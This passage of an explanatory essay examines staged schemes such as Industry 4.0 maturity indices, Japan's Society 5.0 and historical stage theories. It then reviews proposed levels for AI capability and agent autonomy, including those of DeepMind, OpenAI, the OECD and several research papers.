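If Reischauer is right, the prediction was partly meant to get people to act, and such predictions tend to be hard to judge right or wrong. Merkel told business leaders at Davos in 2015 that they had to combine the internet with industrial production quickly, or the leading digital companies would take over that production. She can explain either outcome, by saying that German manufacturers acted in time if they keep their position and were too slow if they lose it.

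### Scales for a single factory

Knowing that a fourth industrial revolution has begun gives a manager little to act on. In 2017 acatech published a maturity index that places individual firms on six stages. The first two, computerisation and connectivity, prepare a firm for Industry 4.0, which begins at the third.

Consider a factory that makes industrial pumps and often delivers late.

1. **Computerisation:** Software controls the milling machines, but each machine works alone and staff type in the settings.
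2. **Connectivity:** The design office sends its drawings straight to the machines, and orders pass automatically from the sales system to the workshop.
3. **Visibility:** Sensors give managers a live picture of production, so they can see that one line is three hours behind.
4. **Transparency:** By analysing the data, engineers find out why. The line slows down whenever a worn cutting tool meets castings from a certain supplier.
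5. **Predictive capacity:** The system estimates that the tool will wear out on Thursday.
6. **Adaptability:** The system orders a new tool and reschedules Thursday's work without waiting for a manager.

Suppose the factory has live data from all its machines, but its engineers still argue about what causes each delay because nobody has combined the machine data with the suppliers' records. Its production is at stage 3, while its spare-parts department, which tracks stock in a spreadsheet and phones the workshop, is at stage 1. Acatech assesses such functions separately and looks at a firm's equipment, information systems, organisation and culture. A manager can use the resulting profile to see that, in this case, the spare-parts department is the cheapest place to start.

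The order of these stages has a better basis than the order of the industrial revolutions, because a firm will find it hard to explain a delay without a record of it, or to predict delays without knowing their causes. The pump maker could still skip some of the work by buying a machine that comes with the manufacturer's wear-prediction service. Acatech also doesn't tell every firm to aim for stage 6. Each firm has to weigh the cost of the next stage against the benefit, and automatic rescheduling may be worth little to a workshop with five machines.

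Singapore's Smart Industry Readiness Index, also from 2017, is similar but doesn't place a factory on a single scale. The government's Economic Development Board developed it with the testing company TÜV SÜD. Assessors score a factory from 0 to 5 on each of 16 dimensions, such as how automated the shop floor is and how well the staff are trained. The pump maker might score 3 for connected machines and 1 for links with its suppliers.

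Both indices describe a firm and suggest where it should invest. They don't estimate how many years the next stage will take or how much profit it will bring, which is the sort of thing the national forecasts were meant to predict.

### The forecasts and the German figures

Some of the predictions had dates but no criterion for judging whether they had come true. Plattform Industrie 4.0 (2014) stated the aim of making Germany the leading supplier of cyber-physical production systems by 2020. Trade statistics have no category for these systems, and "leading" could refer to sales, patents or reputation. *Gesellschaftswissenschaftliche Perspektiven auf Industrie 4.0*, a German paper on the social aspects of Industry 4.0, cites a 2016 forecast by Roth and Siepmann that industry would reach the goal in 2025 at the earliest. Whether it has done so depends on how many factories have to change, and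 by how much, for the goal to count as met.

In 2014 Bitkom, one of the three associations behind the Plattform, and the research institute Fraunhofer IAO estimated that by 2025 Industry 4.0 would raise annual value added in six German sectors by about €78 billion. Value added is the value of what a sector produces minus what it buys from others. In 2015 the consultancy BCG predicted that German manufacturing employment would grow by 6% over ten years. The European Commission had set a target in 2012, before most of Europe had heard of Industry 4.0, of raising industry's share of the economy from about 16% to as much as 20% by 2020. Consultants later promoted Industry 4.0 as a way to reach that target.

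| Forecast or target | What it required | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bitkom and Fraunhofer: €78 billion extra by 2025 | A 23% gain in six sectors, and 30% in machinery | German machinery makers, and manufacturing as a whole, produced a smaller volume of goods in 2025 than in 2013 |
| BCG: 6% more manufacturing jobs in ten years | About 5.6 million jobs in larger plants, up from 5.3 million | Over 5.6 million in 2019, but about 5.4 million in autumn 2025 |
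| European Commission: up to 20% of the EU economy by 2020 | A rise of about four percentage points | Manufacturing's share stayed at around 16% |

The Commission clearly missed its target. BCG's forecast shows how much a deadline can matter, because it looked right in 2019, four years after BCG made it, but wrong at the end of the ten years, when employment was only about 2% higher than at the start.

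The first forecast is the hardest to judge because value added does not always track the volume of goods produced. German manufacturers have moved towards design, research and services, so their value added has held up better than their output of machines and cars. But the study expected an extra 30% in value added from machinery and 20% from cars. German plants built about 5.4 million cars in 2013 and 4.1 million in 2024, and more expensive models made up for only part of that decline.

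Factories did become more automated during this period. According to the International Federation of Robotics, Germany had 282 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2013 and 429 in 2023. A forecaster would have reported a great success by counting robots but a failure by measuring output.

### Why there is no clean test

Bitkom and Fraunhofer forecast that in 2025 the six sectors would produce €78 billion more value added than they would have without Industry 4.0. The sectors produced about €343 billion in 2013. If the figure had been the same in 2025, Industry 4.0 might have added nothing, or it might have added €78 billion to a total that would otherwise have fallen to €265 billion. The forecast doesn't include a baseline for 2025, so no outcome could have refuted it.

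German industry had other troubles after 2018. The pandemic closed factories, Russia's invasion of Ukraine pushed up gas prices, and Chinese companies began to outsell German ones in electric cars and some kinds of machinery. The effect of networked factories is hard to separate from the effects of these events, because no one can observe how German industry would have done without such factories.

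Comparing firms is more promising than comparing countries, but firms choose whether to adopt the technology. A company with growing sales and good managers is more likely to buy networked machines and would probably have grown anyway. Researchers would also have to decide which firms count as adopters. The pump maker with live data in one department and a spreadsheet in another could be classed as an adopter or a non-adopter.

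From 2017, Italy let companies deduct 250% of the cost of certain machines from their taxable income if they connected the machines to the factory's systems. Researchers can get some evidence of the deduction's effects by comparing firms that used it with similar firms that didn't, before and after the change. But the firms that used it may already have been planning to expand, and a study of Italian machine purchases can't show whether Europe is going through a fourth industrial revolution.

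Pfeiffer's simpler objection to the forecasts is that people predict by extrapolating from experience, which is a poor guide if the change really is revolutionary. Forecasters were somewhat inconsistent when they described Industry 4.0 as a break with the past and then gave its effect in billions of euros. They could still have given a rough estimate with a wide range, but few of the published figures included such a range.

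### Industry 5.0

In January 2021, less than ten years after the Hannover launch, the European Commission published a paper on "Industry 5.0". Industry 5.0 was meant to add three goals to Industry 4.0: industry should serve its workers, respect environmental limits and withstand shocks such as a pandemic. Despite the higher number, the Commission said that Industry 5.0 neither replaced Industry 4.0 nor was the next period after it.

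Industry 5.0 is therefore a change of goals, although it is numbered like a new version of Industry 4.0. A factory could pursue these goals with the machines it already has, for example by using its sensors to cut energy use or to spare workers from lifting heavy parts. It could also move towards Industry 5.0 while going back a stage on acatech's index, if its managers again required people to approve changes that the system had been making by itself.

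Industry 5.0's goals weren't entirely new either. In 2013 the German working group had already promised better use of energy, longer careers for older workers and a better balance between work and private life. In effect, the Commission complained that industry and governments had concentrated on efficiency and neglected the other goals. That may well be true, but the claim that Industry 4.0 has neglected its workers is easier to discuss and check than the claim that Industry 5.0 has begun.

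### Japan's fifth society

Japan's cabinet adopted Society 5.0 on 22 January 2016 in its fifth five-year science and technology plan, which also used the name "super smart society". The Cabinet Office's *Society 5.0* places it after hunting society (1.0), farming society (2.0), industrial society (3.0) and information society (4.0). MEXT (2017), an account from Japan's science ministry, places the idea in the context of other countries' programmes to transform manufacturing. Japan extended the ambition beyond factories to care for the elderly, transport, farming and disaster relief.

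The main technical idea of Society 5.0 is a close connection between the physical world and "cyberspace". A town might keep a digital model of its roads, buses and clinics, update it constantly from sensors and use it to test a new bus timetable before changing the real one. In an information society, a person has to look up the bus times and the clinic's opening hours to plan a trip, whereas in Society 5.0 the system would send a vehicle at the right time even if an elderly patient's appointment had moved.

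The definition has changed since then. In 2016 the government described a "human-centered society" that combined economic growth with solutions to social problems. In the sixth plan, adopted in March 2021 during the pandemic, it added resilience against threats, public safety and each person's well-being. The English version, the Government of Japan's *Science, Technology, and Innovation Basic Plan* (2021), treats Society 5.0 as the future society that Japan aims to realise. According to the Cabinet Office's *Integrated Innovation Strategy 2023* (2023), the plan set policy for realising Society 5.0 by 2025, with a view to 2030.

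The cabinet adopted the seventh plan, *科学技術・イノベーション基本計画* (2026), on 27 March 2026. The plan describes the government's target society while only "keeping in mind" the earlier Society 5.0, and doesn't say that Japan has achieved Society 5.0. The government now wants a "strong economy", national security and a life of good health and purpose for each citizen. OECD's *7th Basic Plan for the Promotion of Science and Technology* (2026) draws the same contrast, between a sixth plan built around a social vision and a seventh that gives more weight to basic research, growth and economic security. JST's *The Cabinet Approved 7th Science, Technology and Innovation Basic Plan* (2026) notes that no earlier basic plan had tied science policy to national security in this way.

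So the government did not declare that it had reached Society 5.0 by 2025, and it did not move on to a Society 6.0. It changed its priorities, mostly because of war, trade disputes and the competition over AI and semiconductors. The scheme's sequence of stages, from hunting to smart cities, did not predict that change.

### Budgets, laws and indicators

The name Society 5.0 did influence Japanese policy. The Cabinet Office lists several programmes as ways to realise it, including large research projects shared between ministries, a "Moonshot" programme for riskier ideas and support for smart cities. But the shared research programme dates from 2014, two years before the government introduced Society 5.0, so at least some of the funding was existing spending under a new name.

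The legal change is also hard to attribute to Society 5.0. In June 2020 Japan fully revised its 1995 science and technology law for the first time and added "innovation" to its title (MEXT, 2024). The revised law also covers the humanities and social sciences, which the old one had left out. This fits the argument that engineers can't design a human-centred society alone. But the government had other reasons to want more innovation, and it could have made the same change without a numbered scheme of societies.

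The Japanese government aimed to spend 30 trillion yen on science and technology from 2021 to 2025 and budgeted 43.6 trillion, though some of that sits in funds that agencies will spend later. The target for public and private research spending combined was 120 trillion yen over the same five years. Spending in the first four years totaled 86.3 trillion, an average of 21.6 trillion a year, so meeting the target would have required 33.7 trillion in the fifth.

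For 2026 to 2030, the targets are 60 trillion yen of government investment and 180 trillion in total. According to a footnote in the plan, the 60 trillion includes items that the old definition left out, such as tax breaks and income from a university endowment fund. Under the old definition, the government target is 45 trillion, which is only about 3% more than the 43.6 trillion just budgeted, whereas 60 trillion is over a third more. *Japan to Promote R&D for Dual-Use Goods Technology* (Adnkronos, 2026) reported on the new emphasis on technologies with both civilian and military uses.

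The government judged the sixth plan by a long list of indicators, and the results were mixed.

| Indicator | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of university teachers' working time spent on research | 32.9% (2017) | 32.2% (2022) |
| New doctorates per million people | 120 (2018) | 123 (2022) |
| Science and engineering doctorates hired by industry | 1,176 (2020) | 1,363 (2022), against a target of 2,150 for 2025 |
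| Women among professors and university heads | Not given | 20.1% (2025), against a target of 23% |

Japan also created 51 large start-up companies by the 2024 financial year, exceeding the target. It once ranked fourth among countries by highly cited research papers, but was 13th in 2021–2023.

These facts are useful for understanding Japanese research, but they are very little help in judging whether Japan has become a different kind of society. Professors could spend half their time on research while an elderly patient still has to phone three offices to arrange a lift to the clinic. The new plan's closest indicator of social change is the number of local areas whose smart-city services can exchange data with one another, which was 80 in 2025 and has a target of 180 for 2030. A forecaster could estimate the probability of meeting that target and check the estimate against the result in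 2030.

The Japanese government has been fairly frank that the results of Society 5.0 fell short of the vision. Its 2021 review, in the Cabinet Office's *Outline of the Science, Technology, and Innovation Basic Plan*, found "digitalization for digitalization's sake", with organisations using computers to do their existing work a little more efficiently. Five years after the government announced Society 5.0, Japan was still struggling with the previous stage in the scheme, the information society (Society 4.0).

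The 2026 plan also moves away from treating research as a series of stages. The government notes that companies and universities increasingly do basic research, testing and commercial development at the same time, and it wants to stop supporting each step separately.

### Older histories in stages

Thinkers have long divided history into stages. In lectures at Glasgow in the 1760s, Adam Smith described four: hunting, herding, farming and commerce. He used them to explain why laws differ. Hunters own little worth stealing, so they need little government. Some shepherds own much larger herds than others, and the rich want protection from the poor. Farming makes land valuable and requires rules about who may inherit it, and commerce requires contracts.

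Unlike Smith's, the Japanese sequence has no separate stage for shepherds or commerce, and it divides the modern period into three. The lists differ because Smith was interested in property and Japan's planners in technology, so neither is wrong. In an interview with Hitachi Hyoron, the Hitachi group's technical journal, Yuko Harayama, a member of the government's science council, described the societies in terms of how people organise themselves and create value. She said Society 5.0 is itself an information society, built on top of Society 4.0, which makes it sound more like an improved fourth stage than a fifth one.

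Rostow's *The Stages of Economic Growth* (1960) was bolder, because he offered it to poor countries as a guide to their future. His five stages were traditional society, the preconditions for growth, "take-off", a drive to maturity and an age of high mass consumption. To meet the test for take-off, a country had to, among other things, raise productive investment from about 5% of national income or less to more than 10% within two or three decades.

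Other economists could therefore check it. Simon Kuznets looked for the sudden jump in investment in the historical figures and generally didn't find it at the dates Rostow had given. Alexander Gerschenkron argued that latecomers don't repeat the pioneers' path. Britain had relied on private savings, while Germany used large banks and Russia used the state. Nolan's stages of corporate computing drew much the same objections, that the curve was smoother than the theory required and that late starters took shortcuts.

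Critics also noticed that Rostow's final stage looked very much like the United States in the 1950s, and he subtitled the book "A Non-Communist Manifesto". He presented the future he preferred as the course of history. Someone who wanted a different kind of economy, with less consumption or more public ownership, would seem to be resisting development instead of disagreeing about its goals.

The same objection applies more strongly to Society 5.0. Rostow at least had a real country in mind for his last stage. The Japanese government built the desired results into the definition, so a society counts as 5.0 only if it is human-centred and solves its social problems. Suppose that by 2035 every Japanese town has a detailed digital model of itself, and that employers and the police use it mainly to watch people. The technology would have arrived as predicted, but Japan wouldn't be Society 5.0.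 The steps from hunting to farming to industry don't show whether surveillance or a human-centred society is the more likely result.

The numbering also makes a political choice look like an upgrade. Voters can debate whether a town should spend its money on sensors or nurses more easily than they can argue for staying at Society 4.0.

The planners can reasonably reply that they described Society 5.0 as a vision that Japan should strive for, and a vision is supposed to include what people want. The objection applies mainly to readers who treat the vision as a forecast, and officials who gave it a date made that mistake easier.

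### What a slogan can coordinate

The best defence of both names is that they help people invest in things that are useful only if others invest too. Suppose a machine maker could add a standard data connection to its products for €100,000. It would earn an extra €300,000 if its customers' software supported the same standard, and nothing otherwise. The investment is worth making only if the company thinks the chance of its customers supporting the standard is better than one in three. At 20%, the expected return is only €60,000, so it waits. Its customers make the same calculation about the machine maker and wait too.

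If the chancellor, the industry associations and the unions all announce that networked factories are coming, and the company raises its estimate to 50%, its expected return becomes €150,000 and it invests. If enough companies do this, the standard spreads and the announcement comes true, even though it had little evidence behind it at first. Such a forecast can be useful even if it is poorly calibrated when made.

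There is some evidence that this happened in Germany. In 2015 the Plattform presented a common map of how machines, software and the stages of a product's life fit together, so that engineers from different companies could discuss the same interface. It also developed a standard digital description of a machine that other firms' software can read. In 2023 the International Electrotechnical Commission published the first part of an international standard for this description. These achievements are much smaller than a revolution, but they are probably more useful than the forecasts to a pump maker that buys machines from six suppliers.

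The slogan's share of the credit is less clear. OPC UA, one of the main standards for exchanging data between machines, first appeared in 2006, five years before the Hannover launch, and engineers had long agreed on industrial standards without a numbered scheme. The memorable name probably attracted ministers, money and smaller firms that would otherwise have stayed away, but nobody has measured how large this effect was.

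Coordination from above also has drawbacks. The Tokyo Foundation for Policy Research (2022) criticised Japan's long reliance on top-level councils to steer science policy, and argued that complex social problems call for many groups working from the bottom up. A slogan can just as easily unite people around the wrong project, and it leaves them vulnerable when its sponsor loses interest. In March 2026, the cabinet reduced Society 5.0 to something to keep in mind, while JEITA, the Japanese electronics industry's association, was still describing digital technology as the key to achieving it.

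## What levels have been proposed for AI?

In November 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed levels of progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), modelled on the SAE driving levels. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024) argued in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* that the driving levels had allowed clear discussion of policy and progress, and that AI needed something similar. Companies, academics and the OECD have since proposed many other scales. Most rank either what an AI system can do (capability levels) or how much it does without a person deciding or approving (autonomy levels).

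DeepMind borrowed the format of the driving levels more than their content. An SAE level describes how a person and a machine share the driving, and SAE warns against reading the numbers as a measure of sophistication or as the order in which systems will arrive. DeepMind's main levels rank how well a system performs, and the researchers meant them as successive stages of progress.

### DeepMind's grid of performance and generality

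Morris and colleagues began by comparing nine existing ideas of AGI. These ranged from the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, to Mustafa Suleyman's suggestion that an AI should turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. They drew six principles from the comparison:

1. Judge what a system can do, not how it does it. It doesn't have to be conscious or think like a person.
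2. Require both generality and performance. A model that attempts every kind of task but often gets them wrong doesn't qualify.
3. Count mental tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, but don't require physical ones.
4. Accept a demonstration. Nobody has to put the system to work in the real world first.
5. Test it on realistic tasks that people value, even if these are harder to score.
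6. Define stages on the way to AGI instead of a single finish line.

The resulting grid has performance on one axis and generality on the other. A narrow system handles a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of mental tasks. The last column gives the ratings of general systems in September 2023.

| Performance level | Standard | Narrow example | General systems in 2023 |
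|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | Not applicable |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT and its rivals |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4, Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo, which plays Go | None |
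| 5, Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

"Skilled adults" are people who have the relevant skill, so the grid compares a system's English writing only with writing by people who are literate and fluent in English. A level number also means little without its column. AlphaGo is at Level 4 and the original ChatGPT is at Level 1, but AlphaGo is no closer to AGI because it only plays Go. The same problem arises when a carmaker announces a driving level without saying where the car can drive.

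The grid's main advantage is that it can show when people who disagree about AGI mean different things by the term. Two researchers argued in 2023 that the best language models were already AGI because they could discuss almost anything. Their definition corresponds to Emerging AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, which Morris and colleagues place three levels higher, at Exceptional AGI. People using these two definitions could agree on what the models of 2023 could do and still disagree about whether they were AGI.

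### Which tasks, and how many?

A general system reaches a level if it meets that level's standard on "most" mental tasks. Morris and colleagues don't list the tasks or specify how many a system must pass. They expect the share to be very high but below 100%, since generally intelligent people also have gaps in their abilities.

Suppose a system is tested on 100 tasks. It reaches at least the 90th percentile on 60 of them, falls between the 50th and the 90th on 20, and performs like an unskilled person on the other 20. The system could be placed at three of the five levels, depending on what "most" means. It is an Expert AGI if "most" means more than half, a Competent AGI if it means three-quarters, and only an Emerging AGI if it means 90%.

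The choice of tasks matters as much. Morris and colleagues want testers to keep adding new tasks, so a system's rating could fall even if the system hasn't changed. They also leave open whether some abilities, such as learning new skills, should be required, and whether the people a system is compared with may use tools.

A system can also perform differently in use than in a test. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because it drew better than most people, but thought it might be only Competent in practice because most users struggled to write good instructions. The higher rating applies under the fourth principle.

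Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale: no AI (0), AI as a tool (1), a consultant (2), a collaborator (3), an expert (4) and an agent that acts fully by itself (5). Greater capability "unlocks" higher autonomy levels, but people don't have to use them. For example, even if cars could drive themselves anywhere, a learner taking a driving test would need one that couldn't.

### OpenAI's five stages

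In July 2024, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had shown its staff a scale of its own. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) listed the stages:

1. Chatbots, which can hold a conversation
2. Reasoners, which solve problems as well as people do
3. Agents, which can take actions
4. Innovators, which can help with inventions
5. Organizations, which can do the work of an entire organisation

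OpenAI told its staff that it was at the first stage and close to the second. *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* (Goldman, 2024) more fully defines a Reasoner as a system that solves basic problems as well as someone with a doctorate who has no tools. According to Quartz, an Agent can act on a user's behalf for several days.

OpenAI's stages measure different things. The first concerns whether a system can hold a conversation, the second how well it solves problems, the third how long it can act for somebody, the fourth what its work leads to, and the fifth how much work it can do. AlphaFold arguably fits the fourth description because it has helped scientists make discoveries, but it can't hold a conversation. OpenAI probably had in mind general systems that keep their earlier abilities as they gain new ones. The order is more plausible for such systems, but the published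 descriptions don't include this condition.

Goldman noticed that AGI isn't on the list, so a reader can't tell whether OpenAI would claim AGI at the fourth stage, the fifth or some later one. Axios similarly complained that "human-level problem solving" could be as hard to define as AGI. The comparison with someone who has a doctorate is a little more definite, but OpenAI would still have to choose which problems and which people to use for it.

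### Five roles for the user

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) rank agents by what is left for the user to do. They define an agent as software that includes at least one AI model and acts in an environment, such as a computer's browser and files. Their example is an agent with the same model and tools at every level, which a user asks to explain how generative AI has affected the American economy since 2022.

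- **Level 1, operator:** The user plans the research and opens the websites. The agent suggests search terms and summarises a report when the user asks.
- **Level 2, collaborator:** The agent drafts a plan, which the user edits. They divide the work, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time.
- **Level 3, consultant:** The agent does the research and asks the user which topics to explore further. The user can comment on the report but not edit it directly.
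- **Level 4, approver:** The agent involves the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants approval for an important step.
- **Level 5, observer:** The agent delivers a finished report. The user can read a log of its actions and press an emergency off switch, but can't otherwise intervene.

The agent is equally capable at every level, so Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as its developers' choice. They don't regard a higher level as better. For example, a student learning to analyse data may gain more from a Level 1 agent, and a user who approves requests at Level 4 may stop reading them and agree to everything.

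Feng and colleagues' level names are easy to confuse with DeepMind's. The AI is the consultant at DeepMind's second autonomy level, but the user is the consultant at Feng and colleagues' third. "Agent" is the name of DeepMind's highest autonomy level and OpenAI's third stage, while Feng and colleagues use the word for systems at all five of their levels.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which sorts a company's in-house agents by risk, adopts the five roles as its measure of autonomy.

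Feng and colleagues also want outside bodies to certify an agent's level, and they propose a test to measure it. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone and is at Level 5 if it reaches a chosen success rate. If it fails, a person helps a little more in each round, starting with simple approvals, until it succeeds. The amount of help it needed determines its level.

This test doesn't fit their definition of autonomy very well. They define it by how much user involvement the developers designed the agent to have, but the test partly measures how much help the agent needs, which depends on its ability and the difficulty of the tasks. An agent could be at Level 5 on easy tasks and Level 2 on hard ones. A poor agent designed never to ask for help would fail the first round and get no help in later ones, so it might not get a level at all, even though it is highly autonomous by their definition.

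### Adapting the driving levels to agents

The autonomy scale in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) is closer to SAE's. It also has six levels, from A.0, where the system can act only as its user dictates, to A.5, where it performs all tasks without oversight. At A.2 the system can do a range of tasks, but the user must be ready to take control at any time, like the driver of a Level 2 car. At A.4 it works alone in certain circumstances, much as a Level 4 car does within its operational design domain.

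The two scales match least well in the middle. In a Level 3 car, the person takes over when the system asks or when something fails. At A.3, the system does most tasks by itself but needs the user's input for critical decisions. That is sensible for an agent that books travel or manages accounts, but it gives the user a different role from the driver's.

Two useful parts of the SAE scheme are also hard to transfer to AI agents. The first is the dynamic driving task, which defines the work that the person and the machine divide. Agents have no equivalent, so the meaning of "the majority of tasks" at A.3 depends on which tasks someone chooses to list, as does the meaning of DeepMind's "most". The second is the safe stop. A driverless car can pull over, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's customer records may leave them in a worse state than before. *Agentic Architecture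 of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), another adaptation of the SAE levels, treats a return to an earlier stable state as the equivalent of pulling over. That works for records but not for an email that the agent has already sent.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate an agent's efficacy (how much it can change its surroundings), goal complexity and generality as well as its autonomy, and combine the four ratings into an "agentic profile". They drew up profiles for AlphaGo, ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 with tools and a Waymo car. An agent that controls a power station and one that plays a board game might both need no supervision, but their profiles would show that the first can do far more damage.

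The efficacy rating has the usual problem with ordinal scales. It combines an agent's degree of control over its environment with the type of environment, which may be simulated, able to affect the real world only through people, or physical. An agent that can only observe gets E.0 in every environment. For all other agents, each step up in control or environment adds one point. An agent with complete control of a simulation therefore gets E.3, the same as one with slight control over physical machinery, although nobody has shown that the two are equally risky. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the ratings as heuristics and accept that the weights may need to change.

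### Levels for data agents

Many fields now have their own versions of the driving levels. For example, *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) proposes three levels for medical agents. *A Survey of Data Agents* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes six for AI systems that manage, clean and analyse data, because sellers use "data agent" for both a chatbot that writes a database query and a supposed automatic data scientist.

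Suppose a supermarket chain wants to know why its milk sales fell. At Level 0, analysts do all the work. At Level 1, an AI assistant suggests a query, which an analyst checks and runs. At Level 2, the agent runs queries and corrects its own mistakes, but an analyst has designed the sequence of steps. At Level 3, the agent designs the sequence and the analyst supervises. At Level 4, the agent detects the fall in sales without being asked and investigates it unsupervised. At Level 5, it invents a new statistical method for the problem.

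The step from Level 4 to Level 5 changes what the data agent scale measures, from independence to inventiveness. In driving automation, a car reaches Level 5 by doing the same job in more places. A data agent that invented a statistical method under close supervision would be at Level 5 for inventiveness but at Level 3 or lower for independence.

*Data Agents* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026), a conference tutorial that uses the same levels, places existing systems at Levels 1 and 2 and some newer ones at "Proto-L3". Proto-L3 systems can design a sequence of steps, but only with tools and data that people have selected for them. The label is informative, but it is an in-between level, like the car industry's "Level 2+".

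Zhu and colleagues justify borrowing from SAE's driving automation levels by saying that those levels improved public discussion and clarified who is accountable. But the definitions confuse many people, and the level alone doesn't settle who is liable. The levels did give engineers a common vocabulary, and database researchers could reasonably want one too.

### What an agent can do and what it may do

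In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) use separate scales for the ability and the authority of AI agents at the oil company ExxonMobil. They object that scales modelled on driving tend to combine the two in one number, although an agent's ability and authority can differ. A hospital, for example, may require a senior doctor to be present at an operation that a junior doctor could perform alone.

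| Level | Capability (C): what the agent can do | Permission (A): what people still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognise patterns and return results | Carry out the work, calling on the agent for single tasks ("hands on") |
| 2 | Reason and give advice | Give instructions, then decide and act on the advice ("instructions on") |
| 3 | Plan and complete a task that a person has defined | Supervise; actions need approval, a way to undo them or another safeguard ("eyes on") |
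| 4 | Work out and complete many steps towards a goal | Set goals and limits in advance ("mind on") |
| 5 | Run a whole operation and adapt to changes | Set policies only ("mind off") |

Assessors first determine the capability level, which caps the permission level, so an agent at C3 can't get more than A3. The assessors then consider what could go wrong and whether anyone could undo it, and lower the permission level until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high even at A1, the company has to redesign the system.

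One of ExxonMobil's systems finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It can diagnose the cause of a gap and start a repair by itself, which puts it at C4, but the company allows it only A3 because a bad repair could corrupt other data. Another system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is at C3, but the company limits it to advice (A2) because installing the wrong equipment down a well is hard to undo.

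Under this scheme, a company can withdraw permission after an accident without rating the agent as less able. It can also grant more permission once it can reliably undo mistakes. The SAE levels can't show such changes as clearly, because a Level 4 prototype is still Level 4 while a test driver supervises it.

Using capability as a cap is more questionable, because simple systems are sometimes the safest to leave unsupervised. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day in the background without supervision. Zheng and colleagues would probably rate it C1 or C2 and allow it no more than A2, although its errors might be harmless and easy to find.

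The evidence also comes from the company that designed the scheme and rated its own systems. Zheng and colleagues plan to study how much level assignments vary, but nobody yet knows whether two assessors would give the same agent the same level. Assessors often disagree about technology readiness levels, even though people have had much longer to settle those definitions.

### From ladders to profiles

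A single capability level also can't show that a model is better at some tasks than others. A model may write a good legal summary but forget the client's name by the next conversation. Three recent schemes therefore rate several abilities separately.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), to which Morris contributed, presents a Google DeepMind framework that divides thinking into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition.

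Testers would give an AI system unpublished tasks for each faculty, then give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. The system's score for a faculty is the percentage of those people it outperforms. If a system reached the 95th percentile for reasoning and the 20th for learning, testers would report both figures, with their uncertainty, instead of an average.

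The new framework's percentiles compare a system with adults in general, whereas those in the 2023 grid compare it with people who have the relevant skill, such as lawyers for drafting contracts. A system could beat 99% of adults at drafting contracts and still do worse than most lawyers. The broader sample makes more sense for the new framework because it tests basic faculties, such as attention, in which few people have professional training.

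The framework illustrates its method with three hypothetical profiles but does not include a complete profile of a real system. *Measuring progress toward AGI*, the announcement on Google's blog (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), identified learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition as the faculties with the largest gaps in testing, and offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to find out how each faculty affects performance in real work.

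In 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published nine scales, each for a different area of ability, and rated AI on them. Each runs from 1, for problems that AI solved long ago, to 5, for everything that people can do in that area. Experts award a level if the best systems reliably show most of the abilities in its description. They put AI at 3 for language; creativity; vision; and knowledge, learning and memory. They put it at 2 for social interaction; problem solving; metacognition and critical thinking; handling objects; and robotic intelligence.

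These ratings describe the field as a whole, and no single system had all nine scores. AI got a 3 for creativity because of AlphaZero, a program that found surprising strategies in board games, while language models were typically at 2.

The design of the scales also explains why every score was a 2 or a 3. The OECD's experts put what AI had already achieved in the lower levels and what remained in the upper ones, so the ratings were bound to fall near the middle. They finalised the ratings in November 2024, and the OECD describes the scales as a beta version, so the ratings are a poor guide to the systems of late 2026.

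*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI on ten areas of ability, taken from a leading theory of human intelligence, and adds the scores together. Each area is worth 10%, and a total of 100% means AGI.

| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
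| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing and speech | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The individual scores are more useful than the total because they show that GPT-5 had improved greatly at mathematics and reasoning but still couldn't store lasting memories. The total also depends on the weights, which Hendrycks and colleagues made equal to emphasise breadth. If long-term storage counted for 30% and the other nine areas shared the rest equally, GPT-5's total would fall from 57% to 44%.

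Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system could earn nine points for speed while having no long-term memory, and doubts that such a system could be generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes replacing the simple average. One alternative is to multiply the ten scores and take the tenth root, so that a very low score in one area drags down the total. But a single zero then makes the total zero, which would give GPT-4 and GPT-5 the same result and hide obvious progress. It is hard to find a formula that penalises a serious gap without discarding most of the other information, which is a good reason to publish the profile of ten scores.

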